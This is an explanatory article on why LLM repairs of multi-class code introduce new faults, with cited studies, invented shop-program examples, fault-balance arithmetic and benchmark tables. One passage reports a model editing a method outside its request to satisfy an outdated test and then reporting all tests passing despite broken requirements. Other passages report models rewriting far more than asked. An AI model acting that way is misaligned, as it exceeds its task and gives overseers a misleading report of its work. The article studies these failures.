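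The students then answered questions about their own code, and the agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the others. When everyone had to add features with only the restricted chatbot, the agent users were not much more accurate, although most had started from a better program. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the starting program, the agent users did worse than the others. Those who pasted the task description as a prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code the least. The chatbot was far more limited than ordinary ChatGPT, so the gap between an agent and a normal chat is probably smaller than in this study. But someone who doesn't know which functions their program contains is less likely to notice when a repair removes one.

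## Why can a repair in one class create faults in another?

A repair to one class can break others that rely on the names, data or behaviour of the changed code. Hyun and colleagues studied programs that people built with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 to o1) and traced five categories of errors to repairs. In all five, the new fault lay outside the code that needed fixing. The examples below are invented, apart from the moved method.

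| What the repair did | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an attribute, a named piece of data in an object | 22 | `Product` loses its `description`, which `EcommerceApp` displays |
| Changed the order of a method's parameters | 19 | A caller passes an address where the method now expects a list of items |
| Moved a method to another class | 15 | `add_to_cart()` moves from `ShoppingCart` to `User` |
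| Overwrote a method's name with a new one | 14 | `view_cart()` becomes `get_items()`, and `checkout()` still calls `view_cart()` |
| Dropped a condition | 12 | `checkout()` accepts an address of 101 characters again |

These add up to 82 errors, about 12% of those analysed. Most of the errors left at the end therefore probably came from the first version, but the data don't quite establish this. Hyun and colleagues place 253 errors in the first version and don't assign a phase to another 350, most of which involve missing or misunderstood requirements, so repairs could account for anywhere from 12% to 63% of the total. The low end is more plausible, since people who left out requirements often did so when they asked for the first version.

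The counts also cover only the final programs. They leave out any fault that a repair introduced and the participant later fixed, so 12% is not the rate at which repairs introduce faults.

### Rewriting code that already worked

A chat model asked to correct one line often regenerates the whole class, including the lines that worked. The new version can leave out something that only other classes use. For example, nothing inside `Product` uses the description, so a new version without it looks complete.

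Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured how far models go beyond the necessary repair. They put one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew in advance the smallest repair, which never changed more than two lines. They then gave the functions to models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one function that needed a change to a single line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to check inputs and handle missing values. The one-line repair and GPT-5.4's version passed the same five tests.

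The researchers also collected 530 repairs that passed every test but changed far more than necessary, and used a language model to sort them into overlapping categories. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task anew instead of patching the existing code. About 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. These changes are the most dangerous for other classes, because callers depend on those outputs and side effects. However, the experiment used single functions, so it didn't measure how many callers would have failed.

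Extra code can also be wrong in itself. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a method that decodes device messages. The method needed one new check, that at least two bytes remained before it read a status, but the model added six checks. One of them made the method skip a time value in short messages without moving past its bytes, so the method then read part of the time as the status. No test used a short message, and the whole suite passed.

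Training may encourage models to change more code than a repair needs. In *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), models rewarded only for correct repairs produced more of them as training went on, but the repairs also grew larger. When Zhu and colleagues added a request to the prompt to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average amount of unnecessary change fell by about a third and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points.

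### Guessing at code outside the prompt

A prompt that contains only `Order` and an error message doesn't show the model where other classes create an `Order`. Those classes may appear earlier in the conversation, but the model doesn't reliably use them. If it changes the constructor's parameters from `(items, total, address)` to `(address, items, total)`, Python accepts the old positional calls and stores each value under the wrong name. Missing information may therefore explain the 19 errors of this kind, although Hyun and colleagues didn't test this.

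A coding agent can open the other files, but it still has to recognise what matters in them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested agents running on ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on sequences of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request began in a new conversation, and after each one the researchers ran hidden tests of everything built so far.

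In one project, GPT-5.6 Sol had to change two decorators, which are markers that alter how a Python function behaves, so that programmers could stack them. It checked the project's history for older behaviour to keep, found that the latest commit had added the decorators, and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". But that commit was its own work from the previous request. It redesigned the decorators and passed the new test, but broke two tests of the behaviour that commit had added.

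A language model labelled 44% of the first failures in a sequence as regressions, and the figure rose to 48% after a second model rechecked the doubtful cases. In 1,251 cases a regression broke an existing test, and in 1,111 of those the agent had broken something it had built earlier in the same sequence. The agent was asked to change behaviour rather than make repairs, but repairs pose the same danger to existing callers.

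Instructions alone may not stop an agent from breaking existing code. In *TDAD* (2026), telling an agent to write tests first, without listing the existing tests to check, resulted in a regression rate of 9.94%, higher than with no such instructions. *TDAD* presents a tool that maps which tests depend on which code, so that an agent can rerun the right tests after an edit.

### Passing the reported test and dropping an older condition

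A failing test makes one precise demand, while older requirements may exist only as a few characters in the line that the model is about to replace. Suppose a user of the shop program reports that `checkout()` accepts an address made up entirely of spaces:

```python
# Before: accepts 1 to 100 characters, including only spaces
if not 1 <= len(address) <= 100:
    raise ValueError("invalid address")

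# After: rejects spaces, but has no upper limit
if not address.strip():
    raise ValueError("invalid address")
```

The new check rejects both empty and blank addresses, so the reported test passes. But it omits the 100-character limit, and only a test with a longer address will reveal the omission. This is the same kind of error as the 12 in which a repair dropped a condition.

A model can also break working code to satisfy an outdated test. Cuadron and Gupta describe a case in which Claude Fable 5 had to add a list-writing method to a small library. Two of the library's tests were already failing because they expected a colon that an earlier request had removed from the output. Fable 5 took the missing colon for a fault and put it back, in a method that the request didn't mention. It reported that all 87 tests passed, but the change had broken two earlier requirements. A later request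 in Fable 5's sequence happened to undo the damage. The nine other models completed the list-writing request correctly on their first attempts.

Adding a condition can do as much harm as losing one. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues started with 542 short Python functions and gave six models from 2024 and 2025 seven further requests for each, such as adding input checks or caching. Depending on the model, 40–73% of the functions ended with lower scores on the original tests. Four annotators labelled 384 failures. New checks rejected valid input in 28.6% of them, the largest group, and new logic contradicted the old in another 26.6%.

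Only one of the 384 failures was a mismatch between a method and its callers. This doesn't show that such mismatches are rare in multi-class programs, because the programs tested were single functions, which have almost no callers, and the researchers rewrote the tests' calls when a request turned a function into a class.

### Moving a method while its callers stay behind

The 15 moved methods are the clearest case of a repair in one class breaking another. The code below works through the move of `add_to_cart()` that Hyun and colleagues report, with invented details. Before the repair, the shop looks like this:

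```python
class ShoppingCart:
    def __init__(self):
        self.items = []

    def add_to_cart(self, product, quantity):
        self.items.append((product, quantity))

    def view_cart(self):
        return self.items

class User:
    def __init__(self, name):
        self.name = name
        self.cart = ShoppingCart()

class EcommerceApp:
    def add_to_cart(self, username, product, quantity):
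        user = self.users[username]
        user.cart.add_to_cart(product, quantity)
```

The user reports that this test fails, because `User` has no method called `add_to_cart()`:

```python
def test_user_adds_product():
    laptop = Product("Laptop", 999, "14-inch screen")
    user = User("ada")
    user.add_to_cart(laptop, 2)
    assert user.cart.view_cart() == [(laptop, 2)]
```

The model returns new versions of two classes:

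```python
class ShoppingCart:
    # __init__() and view_cart() stay the same
    def add_items(self, product, quantity):
        self.items.append((product, quantity))

class User:
    # __init__() stays the same
    def add_to_cart(self, product, quantity):
        self.cart.add_items(product, quantity)
```

The test now passes, and each class looks sensible. But `EcommerceApp` still contains the line `user.cart.add_to_cart(product, quantity)`, so adding a product to a cart through the app raises an `AttributeError`. A safer repair would have left `ShoppingCart` unchanged and given `User` a short method that calls the existing one in `ShoppingCart`.

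Searching for the method name does not reliably reveal this fault. A search for `add_to_cart` still finds methods in `User` and `EcommerceApp`, so a hurried reader may conclude that it exists. The call works only if the method exists in the class of the object before the dot, and in Python the reader has to work out which class that is. The 14 overwritten names break callers in the same way, but a search for an old name finds calls with no matching method. A Java compiler would catch both faults, as it would misspelt fields.

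A compiler wouldn't necessarily help if the model had moved the method's body unchanged. In `ShoppingCart`, `self.items` means the cart's list. In `User`, the same words mean a list that belongs to the user, so the model has to create one:

```python
class User:
    def __init__(self, name):
        self.name = name
        self.cart = ShoppingCart()
        self.items = []                    # a second list

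    def add_to_cart(self, product, quantity):
        self.items.append((product, quantity))
```

Two classes now hold what should be the same data. The customer adds a laptop to `user.items`, `checkout()` reads the empty list in `user.cart`, and the shop creates an empty order with a total of zero. The test above would catch this because it checks the cart, but a test that checked `user.items` would pass. If a later repair copies one list into the other at checkout, the order will be right until a customer removes an item and only one list is updated.

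Hyun and colleagues have no separate category for duplicated data. The closest errors they describe are moved methods and ad hoc lists used in place of a class, but they don't attribute these to repairs.

### When repairs add more faults than they remove

The more places rely on a piece of code, the more a repair to it can break. A simple fault balance with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose that a repair round removes the reported fault with probability *p*. The change affects *k* dependent places and leaves each of them inconsistent with probability *q*. On average, the number of faults then changes in each round by

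*kq* − *p*

Suppose each repair removes a fault with probability *p* = 0.6 and adds one in each dependent place with probability *q* = 0.1. With two dependent places, the expected change in the number of faults per round is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so ten rounds remove four faults on average. With eight, it is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so ten rounds add two, even though the model is equally good at repairs. With six, the expected change is zero.

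The user can't see this balance directly, only the tests that fail. Suppose the program starts with ten faults, all of which make a test fail, and that no test exposes half of the new faults. Nobody reports those hidden faults, so nobody repairs them:

| Dependent places | Average change in all faults per round | Rounds until every test passes | Hidden faults by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.4 | 20 | 2 |
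| 4 | −0.2 | 25 | 5 |
| 8 | +0.2 | 50 | 20 |

With eight dependent places, the number of faults that tests expose falls by 0.2 per round, so the user sees slow but steady progress. After 50 rounds every test passes, but the program has twice as many faults as it started with. With better tests, the number of visible faults would have risen from the beginning under the same repairs, and the user would have had a reason to stop.

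Asking a model for more tests helps only if the tests describe the intended behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examined tests that models wrote for 145 pull requests containing injected faults. For 8.4–16.9% of the faults, the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Someone who later repaired such a fault correctly would see a test fail and might well undo the repair.

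Real measurements are more favourable than the last row of the table. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents one repair round after a faulty change and told them which hidden tests had failed. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of the faulty changes, and 12.0% of its rounds broke something that had worked. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 37.1% and broke something in 12.6% of rounds. If every damaging round added one fault, the balance would be roughly −0.3 for Opus 5.5 and −0.2 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Repairs by these models therefore seem to do more good than harm on average, at least when the agent is told which tests failed. But the agents couldn't run the tests they broke, so a user without the researchers' test suite wouldn't have seen those new faults either.

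The fault balance leaves out a good deal. For example, the chance that a repair succeeds probably falls as the easy faults are fixed, and one careless edit can break every caller of the edited code at once. An agent can lower *q* for renamed methods by searching for every caller, but if a method keeps its name and changes its behaviour, the agent will find it harder to tell which callers relied on the old behaviour.

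People's repairs introduce faults too. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan et al., 2011) studies incorrect repairs in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system, all maintained by professionals. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng et al.) describes chains in which the repair of one regression introduces the next. For this reason, engineers who forecast software reliability have long used "imperfect debugging" models, in which a repair may fail or add a new fault, much as in the balance above.

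The developer's blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) gives a rough human rate, quoting the software researcher Capers Jones, who put the share of repairs that contain a new defect at about 7%, and at over 20% in very complex, poorly structured applications. The 12% for current agents lies between the two, but the comparison is loose because Jones counted defects in repairs, while Cuadron and Gupta counted rounds that broke a test. The difference between Jones's two figures is perhaps more useful, since it suggests that a program's structure greatly affects how safely anyone can repair it. The balance would predict this if each change in a poorly structured program affects more dependent places.

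### Does the model lose track of the conversation?

Another possible explanation is that models lose or misinterpret information from earlier in a long chat. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested models by splitting complete task descriptions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across six kinds of task, 15 models performed on average 39% worse than when they received the full description at once. On Python functions, GPT-4.1's score dropped from 96.6% to 72.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 97.4% to 68.1%.

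Models kept about 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, assumed the missing details and then relied on their own wrong answers. The models' best attempts became only somewhat worse, but the difference between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled.

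A user who explains a shop program bit by bit may well run into this problem. It is less clear whether this explains faulty repairs, because the experiment gave models missing requirements, not reports of failures in finished code. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also dispute that models lose any ability. They blame a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes them to mean. Either way, training seems to reduce the weakness. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (May 2026) reported that even frontier models did worse over several turns, but they trained small models to reach 92–100% of their single-turn performance.

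Evidence from programming suggests that forgetting causes fewer failures than conflicts between new code and earlier code or requirements. Ma and colleagues attributed 21.1% of the failures they labelled to lost context and 55.7% to such conflicts. They also tried two remedies on DeepSeek-V3. Repeating the earlier requirements before every request raised the final score from 75.8% to 80.1%, but that run also started 3.6 points higher, so it declined almost as much as the original. Rerunning the old tests after each request, with one retry from the last good version if the score fell, raised the final score to 87.9%. Part of that gain arose because the researchers scored the code with the same tests, but the decline shrank from about 12 points to 3.

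Cuadron and Gupta tested the effect of the conversation more directly with newer models. After an agent had submitted a faulty change, they gave it the next request either in the same conversation or in a new one, keeping the faulty code in both cases. Starting a new conversation made little difference for GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, while Claude Fable 5 failed about four points more often in the new conversation. These agents therefore had trouble mainly because they were building on faulty code, rather than because the conversation was long and full of mistakes.

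Continuing the old conversation can even make agents less likely to break working code. In another test, Cuadron and Gupta told agents that correct code had failed and asked for a repair. GPT-6 Astra broke the code in 1.7% of these needless repairs when it continued the same conversation, and in about 4% when it started a new one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 1.4% and 7.0%, although the 7.0% is based on only 142 repairs.

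## When does another repair round stop helping?

Later repair rounds usually fix a smaller share of the remaining failures than earlier ones. With the small and older models that researchers have tested most, the first three or four rounds brought nearly all the benefit. Easy faults disappear first and hard ones remain, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean the model is getting worse at repairs. When the feedback identifies the exact problem, the success rate can hold steady for several rounds. All of this assumes that the specification stays fixed during the repairs.

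### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, proposed a formula for how quickly repairs lose their effect. They gave 18 models six attempts at each of the 164 short Python functions in HumanEval, a standard benchmark: one attempt to write the function and up to five to repair it. For each attempt they divided the number of functions the model solved by the number still unsolved, and then fitted an exponential curve to the results:

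E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

E(t) is the share that the model solves at attempt *t*, E₀ is the share it solves at the initial attempt (*t* = 0), and λ is the decay rate. The half-life, ln 2/λ, is the number of attempts after which the effectiveness has halved. Two of the models work out as follows:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| E₀ | 76% | 74% |
| λ | 0.46 | 1.33 |
| Half-life | 0.693/0.46 ≈ 1.5 attempts | 0.693/1.33 ≈ 0.5 attempts |
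| First repair, according to the curve | 48% | 20% |
| Second repair | 30% | 5% |
| Third repair | 19% | 1% |

Adnan and Kuhn conclude in *The Debugging Decay Index* that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts. But their pseudocode sets E₀, the decay curve's starting value, to the success rate of the initial attempt, when the model writes every function from scratch. At *t* = 1 the model repairs only the functions it got wrong, which is a different task on a harder set of problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop from 74% to 20% comes before any second repair, so repeated debugging can't have caused it.

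A low decay rate (λ) doesn't always mean that a model repairs code well. Llama 2's effectiveness decayed the most slowly, with a half-life of almost six attempts, but it was very low to begin with. After six attempts, the model had solved 11% of the functions.

The exponential curve fits 13 of the 18 models very well, but it fits GPT-4, CodeLlama and Llama 2 poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved everything within about two attempts, so there was no curve to fit. The late rounds also involve few functions, and Qwen2.5-Coder had only about ten left to solve by the fifth repair. The newest of these models date from the first half of 2025. A HumanEval function also has no other classes that a repair could break.

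Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025), in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*, found a similar decline with PyCapsule, a system that runs the model's code and sends back a tidied error message, allowing up to five repairs. GPT-4 fixed almost nothing more by the third attempt, while a small Qwen2.5-Coder model still made progress at the fifth. PyCapsule's prompt contains only the problem, the latest attempt and the error, so a long conversation can't explain the decline.

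### Harder faults or a weaker model?

A falling success rate is exactly what one would expect from a model whose ability never changes, as long as some faults are harder than others. Suppose a program has 100 faults. Half are easy, and the model fixes each of them with a probability of 80% per round. The other half are hard, and the probability is 5%. On average:

| Round | Easy faults left | Hard faults left | Fixed in this round | Success rate |
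|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 42.5 | 42.5% |
| 2 | 10 | 47.5 | 10.4 | 18% |
| 3 | 2 | 45.1 | 3.9 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 6% |

The model is as good at repair in round four as in round one, but it has run out of easy faults. An exponential curve through the first three rates has a λ of about 0.82, well within the range that Adnan and Kuhn report. The two explanations give different rates only in later rounds, when an exponential curve keeps falling towards zero but the rate in the table levels off at 5%. Only a handful of faults are left by then, so the difference would be hard to detect in an experiment on 164 functions.

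Real faults do differ this much. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, up to four repair attempts on the same 164 functions. The models eventually repaired about 77% of the functions that had failed because of an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. For all seven models combined, the success rate fell from 34% in the first round to 14%, 12% and 4% in the next three. As with PyCapsule, each prompt contained only the problem, the latest code and its error.

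Adnan and colleagues also suggest that stronger models decay faster because they solve the easier problems early. This selection effect probably explains much of the decay, but it may not explain all of it. These prompts all include the failed code, so a model may stick too closely to a bad first idea.

An experiment could separate the possibilities by holding the fault constant. Researchers would take programs that still fail after, say, four rounds, and give each of them to the same model in three ways:

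- with the whole conversation so far
- in a new conversation, with the specification, the current code and the failure message
- in a new conversation, with the specification alone

To test why repair stops helping, researchers could have the model attempt the same repair many times in each of three settings: the existing conversation, a new conversation that keeps the code, and a new conversation without it. If the faults are just hard, the success rates should be about equal. If the conversation history does harm, the model should do better in a new conversation that keeps the code. If the old code holds the model back, it should do better only in the conversation without that code. Comparing round four with round one can't distinguish these causes, since the two rounds deal with different faults.

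Cuadron and Gupta's comparison of old and new conversations resembles part of this design. They found little harm from the conversation history, but they followed each faulty change with a new request rather than a fifth attempt at the same fault.

### Starting again from the specification

Adnan and Kuhn did try something like the third version. A fresh start discards the conversation and the failed code, and the model generates again from the original specification. They kept the total at six attempts and restarted each model at the point where its fitted curve had lost 50% or 80% of its initial value. These are the shares of functions solved for five of the nine models in their results:

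| Model | No fresh start | Fresh start at 50% loss | Fresh start at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |

Across all nine models, the average gain was about 4 percentage points with the earlier restart and 3.5 with the later one. Two models did worse with the earlier restart, by one function each. Restarting cost nothing extra, since the number of attempts stayed the same and some models used fewer tokens (the units of text that providers charge for).

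This still doesn't show that the old conversation was doing harm, because a new version may succeed by luck where the old one failed. Arimbur compared four repairs of one version with generating five separate versions and counting a success if any of them passed. Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate versions (80% against 77%). Llama 3.3 70B did better with repairs (93% against 91%), as did Llama 4 Scout, and Qwen3 32B scored the same with both. The models were set to produce more random output for the separate versions, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But it fits Adnan and Kuhn's results, where Llama 3.1 8B also gained the most from starting again. Fresh starts seem to help most when the model is too weak to make good use of an error message.

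Starting over loses much more with a multi-class program than with a failed ten-line function, which has nothing worth keeping. Discarding a shop program that passes 120 of its 128 tests loses a great deal of working code, and the new version will have faults of its own. A sensible compromise would be to regenerate only the class that repeated repairs have failed to fix, using its part of the specification and the contracts that the other classes rely on, but none of these experiments tested that.

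### Rounds that do help

Early evidence on repair rounds was fairly encouraging. In *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code*, Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) four rounds of feedback on 402 programming puzzles in Python and Java. In one kind of feedback, they told the model only that its code had quality issues. In the other, they also gave it any runtime errors and the output of static analysis tools, which look for problems in code without running it.

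The share of programs that passed their tests rose over the first two rounds and then levelled off, except in Java with vague feedback, where it fell slightly. Detailed feedback did better over the four rounds, and vague feedback introduced more new problems. In one case, the vague message led ChatGPT to replace a working solution with a completely different one that gave wrong answers, while the detailed message led it to change a single loop. GPT-3.5, the model tested, is long obsolete, but the comparison between the two kinds of feedback is still useful.

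Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, extended testing to ten repair rounds. They tested four repair tools, one of them in two versions, and a simple loop that imitates a person repairing code in a chat. Each ran with three inexpensive models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The tasks were writing code, writing tests and translating code between programming languages. The first three or four rounds brought most of the gains, and after five to seven rounds further improvement was close to zero. How the gains changed from round to round depended more on the tool than on the model.

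Comparing two versions of the tool helps explain why. One version showed the model the tests from the start, and the other revealed test results only after a failure. The first repair round multiplied the number of solved tasks almost tenfold when the model had not seen the tests, but added about 5% when it had. After that round, the two versions behaved much alike. Most of the apparent benefit of repair therefore came from information that the first prompt could have included.

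The same thing happens with whole classes. In *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) had eight models write the 100 classes of ClassEval-TDD, a corrected version of the ClassEval benchmark. Each model first identified which methods call which others, so that it could write the called methods first. It then wrote one method at a time, with that method's tests (usually four) in the prompt. The system ran these tests and allowed up to three repairs per method. A finished class counted as correct if it passed a separate set of hidden tests.

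The share of fully correct classes rose by 12 to 26 percentage points over each model's best result without tests, from 59% to 71% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 45% to 71% for gpt-oss-120B. But gpt-oss-120B needed repairs in only 12 of the 100 classes, so repairs could account for at most 12 of its 26 points. The rest probably came from seeing the tests while writing, or from the order of the work.

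Gemini 3 Flash still got only 64% of the classes with calls between their methods fully right, compared with 80% of those without. Repairs based on one method and its tests can easily miss an inconsistency between two methods. Inconsistencies between classes would presumably be even harder to catch, though this experiment used only single classes.

### Why precise feedback matters

A message such as "name `user_cart` is not defined" shows the model where the problem is and what it is, while a bare `AssertionError` shows only that some result was wrong. Adnan and colleagues measured the effect of clearer messages by switching off the part of PyCapsule that turns raw errors into short explanations. Success rates fell by 9% on HumanEval and 12% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Failing tests in both print almost nothing. On a third benchmark, whose tests already have descriptive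 names, success rates fell by only 4%.

With very precise feedback, the decay can vanish. LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, asked four models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, to turn 151 descriptions into SysMLv2, a text language in which engineers set out the parts of a system and how they connect. A checking program then listed every error with its line number, and the model revised its text until the checker accepted it. The success rates per round look nothing like Arimbur's:

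| Repair round | Short Python functions (Arimbur) | SysMLv2 texts (LaVoie and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 of 229 (34%) | 201 of 295 (68%) |
| 2 | 21 of 151 (14%) | 60 of 94 (64%) |
| 3 | 16 of 130 (12%) | 23 of 34 (68%) |
| 4 | 4 of 114 (4%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

The last two SysMLv2 texts passed within seven rounds. Here too, each prompt contained only the description, the current text and the list of errors.

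Repeated repair doesn't have to stop helping. We can't attribute the difference to the feedback alone, because the models were newer and the task was different. The checker also accepts any consistent text, even if it describes the wrong system. The errors it reports are more like a misspelt field or a missing parameter than a forgotten business rule. This suggests that repair rounds on a multi-class program remain useful as long as a compiler or type checker can point to the mismatch, and become less useful sooner when the only evidence of a fault is a wrong total.

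### Errors that survive a repair

LaVoie and colleagues also followed 1,502 errors from one repair round to the next. The model removed 1,262 of them (84%) in a single round. For 155 of the 240 that remained, the model had left the flagged text untouched. For the other 85, it had changed the text without removing the error.

If the model never touched the faulty line, another round may well succeed when the prompt quotes that line and asks for a change there. If the model changed the line but didn't fix the fault, repeating the message is less likely to help. The model probably lacks some information, such as the correct form of a declaration, which a working example might supply.

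However, a model may have tried to repair an error even if it left the flagged line unchanged. When a name is undefined, the right repair is often to add the definition somewhere else. In the shop program, the error message about the `ShoppingCart` pointed to a line in `Order`, but the fault was in `checkout()`. A model that edited `checkout()` incorrectly would leave the flagged line unchanged, and LaVoie and colleagues' method would count that as no attempt. The 155 cases therefore include an unknown number of failed repairs made elsewhere.

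Some failures survive every repair because the test or description is wrong, not the code. Before their main experiment, Liang and colleagues corrected ClassEval's contradictory descriptions and unreliable tests. Gemini 3 Flash's share of fully correct classes then rose from 25% to 57% without any repair rounds. When a test contradicts the specification, more rounds can only make the code fit the wrong test. After two or three failed repairs of the same fault, it makes sense to reread the test.

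### The turning point

A round can fix something and still not be worth running, because it may also break something. The fault balance for a single round extends naturally to a series of rounds in which success becomes less likely. Suppose the chance of removing the reported fault starts at *p*₀ and decays at the rate λ, while each round adds *r* new faults on average. After *t* rounds, the next one removes as many faults as it adds when

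*p*₀e^(−λt) = *r*, which gives *t* = ln(*p*₀/*r*)/λ

Take *p*₀ = 0.6, *r* = 0.15 and the λ of 0.46 from Qwen2.5-Coder. Then *t* = ln 4/0.46 ≈ 3.

| Round | Faults removed | Faults added | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

The first three rounds help, the fourth has no net effect, and the fifth does harm. Halving the damage to *r* = 0.075 moves the turning point to four and a half rounds. Only λ comes from data, and it describes short functions, so the result is an illustration, not a rule to stop after three rounds.

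The calculation works whether success falls because the model becomes less reliable or because only hard faults are left. But if hard faults are the reason, the limit applies to each fault rather than to the whole program. After three rounds on a fault in the order history, a user can try a new fault in the login, where the chance of success may be near *p*₀ again. Fifty rounds may therefore be reasonable if each addresses a different fault, even when ten rounds on a single fault are not.

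Repair rounds help least when the model is given no evidence of a failure. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked two small models to find and fix bugs in short C++ programs, without tests, error messages or any record of earlier rounds. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one edit at a time, it broke a correct program in about 29% of rounds and repaired an incorrect one in about 2%. When it rewrote the whole file, the figures were 17% and 10%.

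At those last rates, another round of blind repair increases the number of correct programs only if fewer than about 38% are already correct (0.10/(0.10 + 0.17), before rounding), because it can also break correct programs. In some programs, the model also kept adding and removing the same changes, and a few programs alternated between a correct and an incorrect version. A user who sees an earlier version of the code return has good reason to stop.

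For current agents, the turning point could come much later. Cuadron and Gupta measured a repair rate of 44.5% and a breakage rate of 12% for Claude Opus 5.5. With these as *p*₀ and *r*, about three rounds would be useful if success decayed as fast as Qwen2.5-Coder's, and about 13 if λ were 0.1. Their experiment stopped after one repair round, so it doesn't show which estimate is closer.

The older counts are a poor guide for agents, which can search the other classes, print intermediate values or write a smaller test between rounds. The models in those experiments could not, and each of these steps can turn a vague failure report into a precise one. Since an agent also repeats repairs on its own, three failed requests may involve dozens of failed repairs, so the remaining faults are likely to be hard to fix or beyond the reach of its tests.

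## What happens to a program that a model extends many times?

Once a program is in use, its specification usually changes as people ask for new features, and the model has to build each one on code it wrote earlier. In long tests of this kind from 2026, coding agents kept adding features that at least partly worked, but they also broke older features, and their code became more tangled. It is harder to tell how much of this decline comes from the agents' own earlier code.

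### Thirty-six programs that keep growing

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, an agent receives a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it receives a new specification and the folder containing its earlier code, but not the earlier conversation, so it can learn about its past decisions only by reading the code.

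In one problem, an agent builds a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool searches Python files for exact text and simple patterns. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds patterns that match the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that assumed Python throughout its first version has a lot to rewrite at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

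The specifications describe only the program's inputs and expected outputs, so the agent chooses its own classes and functions. It never sees the tests or their results, and nobody reports failures to it. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent extends a program without the corrections that a user would normally ask for.

Orlanski and colleagues score each checkpoint in three ways:

- **Strict:** the program passes every test, including the tests from all earlier checkpoints.
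- **Isolated:** it passes every test of the new checkpoint, whatever happens to the older ones.
- **Core:** it passes the new tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows directly, leaving out hidden edge cases and error handling.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, 14.8% (29 of 196 checkpoints), and no model got through any problem without failing a test. The researchers had dropped problems that a strong agent could solve in one go, so the remaining ones are harder than ordinary requests.

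Newer models have made little difference to the strict score. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a results page run by a company that helped fund the benchmark, listed these scores on 21 November 2026, when it did not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2:

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% |
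| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% |

GPT-6 Astra scored only three checkpoints higher than GPT-5.5. The newer models usually implement what the specification explicitly requires, but on most checkpoints they still miss at least one edge case or break earlier functionality.

### Harder requests or worse code to build on?

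The core score, averaged over the models, fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. The agents' earlier code may have contributed to this drop, but so may the way the benchmark counts failures and any greater difficulty of the later requests.

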